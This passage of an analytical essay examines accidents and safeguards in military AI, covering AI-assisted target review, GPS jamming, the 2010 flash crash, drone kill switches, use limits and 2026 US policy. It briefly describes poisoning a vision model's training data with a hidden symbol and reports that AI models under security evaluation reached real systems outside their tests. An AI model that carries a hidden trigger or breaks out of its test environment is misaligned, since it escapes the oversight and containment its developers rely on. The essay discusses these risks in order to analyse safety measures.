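People also make these mistakes without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision, especially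 in close combat among civilians.

Software could do the same for a target list. It can compare every record with the latest satellite image and pick out those that no longer match, without the fatigue a human reviewer would feel by the 900th. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that should rule it out. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many real errors they catch or how often they raise false alarms.

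Whether such a check helps depends partly on what reviewers stop doing once they have it. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, that hurried reviewers catch seven in ten by themselves, and that they recognise every wrong target the software flags:

| Arrangement | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|
| Reviewers look briefly at every target, without AI | 3 |
| AI flags nine of the ten, and reviewers look only at flagged targets | 1 |
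| AI flags five of the ten, and reviewers look only at flagged targets | 5 |
| AI flags five of the ten, and reviewers still look briefly at all the others | 1.5 on average |

If reviewers rely completely on an automated check, a good one still saves lives, but a mediocre one makes things worse. Some Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven for a check that it wasn't performing at the time. Reviewing every target is also more practical than it sounds. At ten minutes a target, 20 reviewers could compare 1,000 records with recent images in a little over eight hours.

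Commanders could also use the time that AI saves to approve more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Limiting how many targets each reviewer may approve in a shift would keep some of the saved time for checking, but it would slow the campaign.

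The last row of the table holds only if people and software miss different errors, but they will often miss the same ones if both work from the same records. Palantir's new check could have caught the mistake at Minab if it compared the old entry with recent images, or if it could read the separate system that held the analyst's 2019 note. With only the main targeting database, it would have found the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, as the planners did.

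## What new targets and failure modes do the controls create?

An enemy who can alter a target database can also defeat the software that checks targets against it. Other controls have similar weaknesses because they depend on sensors, radio links, codes and computers. These can fail by accident, and in war an enemy will try to make them fail. A control is therefore worth having only if it prevents more harm than these weaknesses could cause.

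### Attacks on sensors, links and data

An opponent can break into an automated weapon's software or send it false data (spoofing). They can also exploit the software's predictable rules without tampering with it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

Signals from navigation satellites are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by these signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur shells hit their targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

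At a 70 per cent hit rate, a crew that keeps firing until it hits misses about 0.4 times for each hit, on average. At 6 per cent, it misses almost 16 times, or about 37 times as often. Guidance is still valuable overall, and Scharre credits precision weapons with dramatically reducing civilian casualties. The danger comes when a commander approves a target beside a house because he expects the shell to be accurate, and doesn't know that the enemy has learned to jam it.

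Identification codes can also help the enemy. An aircraft that answers a radio query reveals where it is, so a pilot near enemy receivers may want to switch the equipment off. Doing so makes the aircraft look hostile to its own side. If the enemy learns the codes, its aircraft can pass as friendly.

Learned systems give an opponent more to attack. Scharre describes a 2015 study that used images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Neural networks classified them as animals or objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. An enemy could also corrupt the training data. Suppose somebody slips 200 pictures of tanks into a training set of a million, each tank painted with a small symbol and each picture labelled "lorry". The trained system would score almost the same as before on ordinary test pictures, because none of them shows the symbol, but in battle it might classify a tank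 with the symbol as a lorry.

An enemy can exploit even a rule that protects people. American bases use a gun system called C-RAM to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. It automatically marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, and a person confirms every target before the gun fires. An enemy who knew about the zones could fire rockets while an aircraft was landing. Soldiers could paint a red cross on their trucks to deceive a drone programmed to spare ambulances. These rules probably prevent more deaths than they cause while such tricks are rare. If the tricks became common, commanders would want to drop the rules, and real ambulances would lose their protection.

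An enemy can jam the data link to a guided weapon, but the link can also let an operator prevent an accident. On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters expected a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it by watching pictures from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed the unmistakable outline of an Orthodox church and nothing that was clearly a radar. A weapon that could only fly to the coordinates would have hit the church.

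### Data centres in the Iran war

Large AI systems run in data centres, so an attack on a building far from the front could disable software that armed forces use to find or check targets. Early on 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone exploded near a third centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it.

In early coverage, Reuters' *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026) did not identify the objects, and Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) left unclear whether Iran had aimed at the buildings. By September, a Wall Street Journal report, republished in Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, described American data centres as deliberate targets. It also reported that Iran's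 Revolutionary Guard had accused several American technology companies of contributing to the attacks on Iran and had threatened them.

More than six months later, over 130 computing services at the Abu Dhabi site and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and Amazon had restored only five at each. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran said in July it had struck the hub again, this time with cruise missiles. The Wall Street Journal's later account traces the outage to the March attacks and does not mention a later strike, so Iran's claim needs better evidence.

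When Iran attacked Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, civilians lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American armed forces run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but that they did not disclose whether the attacks had affected their operations. The attacks show that an enemy can reach commercial data centres, but there is no public evidence that they weakened American targeting.

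The strikes also defeated a standard form of redundancy. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. Tom's Hardware reported that the strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline. If each zone failed independently on one day in 1,000, at least two would be down on the same day about once in 900 years, but a wave of drones can hit several zones in one night.

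Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, where the same attack could not reach it. The Emirates generally has strict rules about where domestic companies keep their data, meant to keep it under national control. Those rules had also kept the data within range of Iranian drones, and the government had to let some companies move data abroad.

An armed force that depends on data centres needs a slower way to do the same work when one fails. For example, a command that has relied on AI to review targets can approve far fewer each day or let reviewers skip most of the checks. Approving fewer is much safer, but it requires reviewers who still know how to check targets without AI and a commander who will accept the delay.

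### One fault in every copy

When a soldier mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, the soldier beside him may see it correctly. Scharre argues that this variation among soldiers protects an army from mass mistakes. Identical weapons lack this protection because a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them, as it was in the F-22s that crossed the International Date Line.

Average accident rates can hide this danger. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each face one difficult decision during an operation, and each has a one-in-100 chance of attacking the wrong target. Now suppose 1,000 identical drones take their place. The drones make no mistakes in 999 operations out of 1,000, but in the remaining one, conditions trigger a shared fault and every drone attacks the wrong target.

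| | 1,000 soldiers | 1,000 identical drones |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per operation | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of an operation with no wrong attacks | 0.004% | 99.9% |
| Wrong attacks in a very bad operation | About 25 | 1,000 |

The drones are ten times safer on average. They also have about a 60 per cent chance of completing 500 operations without a mistake, so their commanders might well come to trust them completely. A single mistaken operation could then kill more people than the soldiers would have killed by mistake in dozens of operations. An enemy who discovered the fault would probably wait until the most important battle to exploit it.

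Scharre describes a milder version of this problem in Iraq. The United States and its allies had sixty Patriot batteries there, and the conditions that led one to misidentify a British Tornado could have recurred. After the first shooting, people stopped the batteries from firing automatically, but a second shooting still followed. He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

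He slightly overstates the contrast between people and machines, because armies work hard to make soldiers behave alike. Patriot crews had the same training and had learned to trust the same software, so many of them might have accepted the same wrong identification. Still, one crew's mistake could warn the others, and they did not need a new software release to become more careful.

Engineers respond to this risk by diversifying the software. If the drones run four independently developed programs, with 250 drones on each, and each program has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in an operation, the average is still one wrong attack per operation. Failures are about four times as frequent, but nearly all involve 250 drones instead of 1,000. All four programs would fail together only once in a trillion operations. Diversity therefore makes the worst accidents smaller or rarer without reducing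 the average number of wrong attacks.

Making the programs independent is difficult because programs trained on the same pictures may share blind spots. Four programs also cost more to test and maintain, which is hard to justify to an official who sees only the average. Using the same program in every weapon, by contrast, lets engineers who find a fault correct it in all of them at once.

### When rival systems react to each other

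Each side can test its own machines, but not against the software an enemy will actually use. The best-documented example of what may follow comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour.

On May 6, 2010, investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track an index of 500 large American companies and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The fund's program set the pace of sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The official report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes what happened next. The times and falls below come from the extracts in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* and the summary in FOW's *Big E-Mini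 trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| New York time | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's automated sale begins |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | E-mini prices fall about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Prices fall another 1.7% while fast trading programs pass contracts among themselves |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices soon begin to recover |
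| 3:08 | E-mini prices are nearly back to their earlier level |

In those 14 seconds before the halt, the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster when volume rose.

The loop can grow without any program malfunctioning. Let *V* be the volume of other trading in a minute and *S* the number of contracts the fund sells. If every contract it sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in the next minute, its sales in that minute are

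0.09 × (*V* + *kS*).

With *k* = 5, sales settle at about 0.16*V*. But if *k* is above about 11, each minute's sales exceed the last by a growing amount until something outside the loop stops them. This model is much simpler than the real market, but it shows how other people's programs can respond in ways that make a sensible-looking rule dangerous.

Individual share prices swung more than the index. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 per cent away from earlier prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The selling fund had made a similarly large sale before, but that time it used people as well as a program and took about five hours.

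Researchers still argue about what caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders kept trading in the same pattern as prices fell, which suggests that they did not suddenly turn against the market. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market. A senior regulator said the trader's conduct was significantly responsible for an imbalance in orders that helped cause the crash. If so, behavioural hacking was partly to blame. Both explanations are relevant to war, where opponents may set off a spiral by accident or on purpose.

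In 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar after it locked onto his aircraft, which shows how such a spiral could start. Engineers could have tested the two systems together because both belonged to the United States, whereas two enemies would have to guess each other's rules.

### Why nobody can halt trading in a war

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits its five-second halt with giving buyers time to return. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but according to the official account, prices did stabilise when trading resumed. The halt worked because every E-mini trade passed through one exchange. During the pause, traders could change or cancel orders but not complete trades. Exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

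Nobody can stop the weapons of two opposing armed forces at once. Each side can stop its own, but if only one does, it may lose its weapons. Neither can be sure that the other has paused, and deaths cannot be undone. Scharre concludes that armed forces must build their own ways of stopping a spiral of escalation.

Low prices also eventually attract buyers, which limits a market's fall, whereas an attack usually provokes a counter-attack. But a battle between machines might develop more slowly than a stock market crash, because missiles take seconds or minutes to arrive and ships run out of them. There is no well-documented case of rival autonomous weapons escalating in this way. The financial evidence shows that such spirals can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how likely they are in war.

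Engineers can still remove some of the danger without an enemy's cooperation. A price limit would probably have stopped the fund's sale early. Similarly, a ship's defences could fire automatically at an approaching missile but require a person's approval before attacking whoever launched it. This would delay the counterattack, which would widen the fight, without slowing the defence that protects the crew. The delay would do harm only if the enemy used it to launch again.

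### Safeguards and tests that cause accidents

Some controls do harm while working exactly as designed. Many trading firms had programs that shut down automatically when prices moved too far. This was sensible protection against bad data for a single firm, but according to FOW, so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. In the data centre attacks, water from the fire suppression systems caused additional damage, according to an Amazon statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

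A drone fleet could have the same problem as the market. If every drone guarding a base stops when it loses satellite navigation, one jammer can disable them all. If they keep firing without it, they may hit friendly forces. Perrow would recognise the automatic stop as another safeguard that creates a new way for the system to fail.

Safety tests can also affect real systems. AI developers run security evaluations to find out whether a model could break into computer systems, so that they can prevent that kind of harm. In 2026 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real systems outside the test. NORAD had a comparable failure in 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on its live warning screens.

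Testers have good reasons to take some of this risk. Testing a weak model in an unrealistic setting would reveal little about what a capable one could do. Suppose developers run 10,000 evaluations and two of them each harm an outside organisation. If the results help developers prevent 100 break-ins after release, the tests have done much more good than harm. Even so, the two organisations never agreed to take part, and better isolation might have protected them without making the tests less useful.

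Isolation means physically separating the test from anything it could damage, as NORAD eventually did with its test centre. For a weapon, it might mean removing the explosive and cutting every connection to operational networks. This also makes the test less realistic. A drone that behaves well on a closed range may still fail when it has to share data with ships and aircraft, so at some point engineers have to connect it, preferably one link at a time.

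### Failing safely and switching off

Engineers also try to make systems fail gracefully, so that a fault leaves them less capable but still safe. This is easier when a system has a safe state to return to. After an earthquake off Japan in 2011, three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as planned, but their cores still needed cooling. Waves over 40 feet high then topped the plant's 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of its 13 backup generators, according to Scharre, and the reactors overheated.

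Another common fallback is to hand control to a person, which can also fail. In June 2009 the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings. But they then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. The autopilot's designers had assumed that the pilots could take over safely without warning.

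The most direct fallback for weapons is a radio link that lets operators recall or disable them. Suppose that 1,000 drones each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target during an operation, which gives an average of one wrong attack. If operators can stop nine out of ten of these attacks in time, the link prevents an average of 0.9 per operation. But an enemy who broke into the link might take over the whole fleet. If the chance of this is one in 10,000 per operation, and all 1,000 drones would then attack the wrong targets, the link adds an average of 0.1 wrong attacks. On these figures the link is worth having, and would remain so until the chance of a takeover rose to about one in 1,100. However, it would still create a risk of all 1,000 drones attacking the wrong targets in one operation, which independent faults would almost never cause.

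Engineers can make that disaster less likely by designing the link to carry a coded order to stop but no order to attack. An enemy who stole the code could then disarm the drones and expose the troops they were protecting, but couldn't turn the drones on their owners.

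## Do limits on use prevent accidents that engineering cannot?

An order to stop can help only once something has gone wrong. Armed forces can also decide in advance where, when and how often a weapon may act, or not to use it at all. For example, the US Air Force ended the airborne alert flights that had led to the Palomares and Thule accidents in 1968, and it did so without changing anything inside the bombs.

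### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

Charles Perrow ended *Normal Accidents* by asking how much harm each hazardous technology could do and how costly it would be to manage without it. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict ocean shipping and some genetic research, and tolerate chemical plants and airliners while improving them. For military AI, his three choices might mean:

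| Choice | Autonomous weapons | AI in command |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Ban weapons that choose human targets by themselves | Keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Let a ship's gun fire by itself only at incoming missiles on the open sea | Cap the number of AI-proposed targets that each reviewer may approve in a shift |
| Tolerate and improve | Use the weapons widely and correct faults as they appear | Let AI draft target lists and intelligence reports, and correct its errors |

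If a weapon is banned, nobody has to estimate how often it would fail. But a warship that isn't allowed to fire automatically could lose its crew to a missile that arrives faster than people can react, and a government that gives up a useful weapon can't be sure that its rivals will do the same. In 1984, Perrow called for abandoning nuclear weapons, and nine countries have them today.

Tolerating accidents and learning from them has worked well in aviation, where investigators can study one crash before the same fault causes many more. This approach suits a cargo drone that sometimes drops its load in the wrong field, but it is much riskier with armed drones that share one program, because they could all fail in the same battle. The remaining option is to restrict their use, as most current proposals for autonomous weapons would do.

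### What a limit changes

Limiting the area a weapon can search reduces the number of things it can mistake for a target. Suppose a drone's software takes 2 per cent of tractors for tanks, and farmland has one tractor in every two square kilometres. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres will mistake an average of one tractor for a tank per flight. A drone confined to two square kilometres will do so about once in fifty flights.

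A time limit makes a weapon less likely to attack on outdated information. Suppose the attackers know that there is no civilian radar in the area at launch, but civilian ships with radar similar to the target's arrive at random, about one every two hours on average. The chance that one arrives during a HARM missile's four and a half minutes of flight is about 4 per cent, against 71 per cent during a Harpy drone's two and a half hours. Limiting the Harpy's flight to 15 minutes would reduce the chance to 12 per cent.

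Limits on target type also make mistakes less likely, as long as instruments can check whether a target falls within them. Instruments can measure an object's speed, for example, but can't determine whether a person is a civilian.

Limits on the number of shots and on speed leave the weapon just as likely to make a mistake, but they reduce the damage and give people time to notice the mistake, which in Perrow's terms loosens the coupling.

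### Two shots an hour

Suppose a base has an automatic gun that can fire once a minute. A software fault makes it classify friendly aircraft as enemy drones, and people need 30 minutes to notice. With no limit on firing and enough aircraft in range, the gun could fire 30 times before anybody stops it. A limit of two shots in any hour would not make the fault less likely, but it would reduce the possible damage by cutting the maximum from 30 shots to two.

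The limit costs something in a real attack. If ten enemy drones arrive within an hour, the unlimited gun can engage all ten and the limited gun only two. Let *p* be the daily chance of the fault and *q* the daily chance of such an attack. The limit prevents 28 wrong shots when the fault occurs and lets eight drones through when the attack comes. If a wrong shot and a missed drone do equal harm, the limit is worth having when

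28*p* > 8*q*,

or when the fault is more than about 0.29 times as likely as the attack. A base that expects a mass attack once in ten years and the fault once in twenty should accept the limit. A base under attack every week should not.

A better rule might let the gun fire twice and then wait until a person confirms that both shots hit the right targets. In a real attack, the crew could let it fire again within seconds. They might also approve without checking, as people supervising reliable machines tend to do.

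The limit also has to apply to the combined shots of all guns with the same software, since with a limit of two shots per gun, a hundred guns could still fire 200 wrong shots. The device that counts the shots should be separate from the software it restrains, so that one fault can't disable both.

It also matters whether the limit is built into the weapon or is only an order. A crew can undo an ordered limit by mistake, as Scharre thinks a Patriot crew did before shooting down an F/A-18 in 2003.

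### The rules in late 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest published version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or get the operator's input.

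Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision of this policy added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior reviews. Aegis and Patriot defend against such attacks, so the strictest part of the policy does not cover the type of system involved in the shootings of 1988, 2003 and 2024.

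On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, quoted the memorandum's instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing. No revised directive seems to have become public, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

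Yearly reviews could tighten the rules as well as loosen them. Republican senator Mike Rounds, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said any AI policy may be out of date within six months.

The Pentagon's unpublished doctrine on choosing targets, revised in April 2026, foresees AI that starts actions while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine also says the speed of future wars "may require" completely autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal problems. This is a forecast, not permission to use such weapons, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

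A Senate committee wants to put stricter rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's bill would require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. NOTUS reports that the bill would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

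The bill also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the directive already does, but doesn't define the phrase in detail. An engineer can't test a gun against that requirement the way they could test whether it fires more than twice an hour.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. A group of experts now leads the talks and works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. International talks have no agreed definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

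The group's draft nevertheless includes limits on target types, duration, area and scale. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The talks have not produced binding rules.

The United States and China agreed on a narrower limit in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This applies Perrow's first choice to a single use of AI, one that neither leader seemed to want. The agreement doesn't cover AI that processes warnings, so a president could still decide to use nuclear weapons because of a machine's mistake.

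In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. China also mentioned an AI dialogue in its account.

### The pressure to move quickly

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (Center for a New American Security, 2018) that superior technology does not make a country secure. Military strength may deter attacks but not accidents. Rivals soon acquire similar technology, perhaps with lower safety standards, and as the number of systems grows, they can interact in more ways. Danzig expected the United States to lose control of some of what it builds. He thought keeping people in the loop would help less and less, and wanted designers to pay more attention to recovering from failure.

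Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there is no arms race in the usual sense, because AI research took only about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. He worries that governments that believe they are in a race will cut their tests short.

He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly forwards. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. According to the programme's manager, meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case is good evidence that hurry causes accidents, but not that foreign competition causes the hurry.

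Hegseth sees delay itself as a danger, because an enemy who adopts AI sooner may win battles and because soldiers need protection in the meantime. This reasoning underlies the strategy in three memos of 9 January 2026, which set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

In September Hegseth applied this reasoning to defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials will give interim approval.

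This argument has some historical support. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that leading Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted already mature breech-loading and repeating rifles. Their army probably fought less well as a result.

A simple comparison shows when each side is right. Suppose that testing takes *T* days, that the system would save *s* lives a day, and that there is a chance *f* of a fault that would kill *D* people if testing didn't find it. If testing always finds the fault, it is worth the wait when

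*fD* > *sT*.

If a drone defence would save one life every five days in a war, delaying its use for 90 days of testing would lead to 18 deaths. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that would kill 50 people, testing would save five lives on average, so the force should use the defence at once and keep testing it. In peacetime the same delay would lead to almost no deaths. For AI that might help to start a war by mistake, a fault could kill so many people that testing is worthwhile even if the fault is unlikely. Hegseth's argument is therefore strong for drone defences in a war and much weaker for AI in strategic command.

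Deadlines can create pressure even when no enemy does. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for autonomous weapons to begin work by 1 October 2027. Although the deadline is for the command itself, officials may feel pressed to have weapons ready by then.

Armed forces have their own reason for caution, since an unreliable weapon is of little use to them. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, argues that militaries want systems that work and that they can control. The leaders of the project to create the new command wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

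An interceptor would probably fail such a contest if it often hit friendly jets, but not if it did so very rarely. The contest also might not measure harm to people outside the force, such as farmers whose tractors a drone mistakes for tanks. Horowitz himself thinks the danger is greatest when a technology is new and people expect more of it than it can do.

Recent evidence on how carefully the Pentagon's developers work is mixed. In October 2026, GAO reported on a survey of officials responsible for ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor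 the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to judge the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

### Sharing information about accidents

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control treaties on AI, because private companies lead the work and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. Compliance would also be hard to verify. A limit of two shots an hour may be a few lines of code, which the weapon's owner could delete after an inspection.

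Fujimoto and Benz point to confidence-building measures as another option. Puscas's *AI and International Security* describes these as flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust between states or preventing escalation. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which governments would share information about how they use military systems that include machine learning. He bases the idea on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

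In the 1960s American and Soviet naval ships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker scraped against two Soviet warships on consecutive days. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and to signal their intentions. It forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies also agreed to exchange information about collisions and other incidents, and to meet every year to review how the rules were working.

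American naval officials reported far fewer dangerous encounters after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets watched each other at close range in the Mediterranean, and neither fired on the other. Some of the improvement may have come from better relations between the two governments in the early 1970s. But the navies still used the agreement in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again, which suggests that officers found it useful. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over territorial waters.

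An agreement on autonomous weapons would be harder to carry out than one on how ships behave at sea. When a ship cuts across another's bow, both crews can see and photograph it. The cause of a drone's mistake may lie in software that its owner wants to keep secret, just as the Pentagon has withdrawn weapon test reports from public view. Engineers would also have to write each new rule into a drone's software and test it, while a ship's captain can follow a new rule the next morning.

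The other side also has to believe the report. If a government would claim a malfunction even after a deliberate attack, the claim alone is no evidence of an accident. Grounding every drone with the same software would be more convincing, because a country planning a second attack would be reluctant to do that.

States must also report accidents quickly. India took two days to explain its accidental missile launch in 2022, and in a crisis that could be far too long.

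Regular talks are not enough without a procedure for emergencies. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold talks on military safety at sea, but when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, China held the American crew for 11 days. For the new AI channel to work better, the two governments would need to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, who contacts whom and how soon. With those rules, the channel might have helped calm a dispute if American forces had boarded the Chinese ship that a chatbot had wrongly linked to nuclear weapons.

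Reports of this kind mostly keep one accident from leading to something worse. To prevent the next accident, they would have to explain what went wrong inside the machine, as accident reports do in aviation. Allies that operate the same weapon have good reason to share that explanation with each other. Rivals may admit only that a shot was a mistake, but even that could give the other side a reason to wait before firing back.
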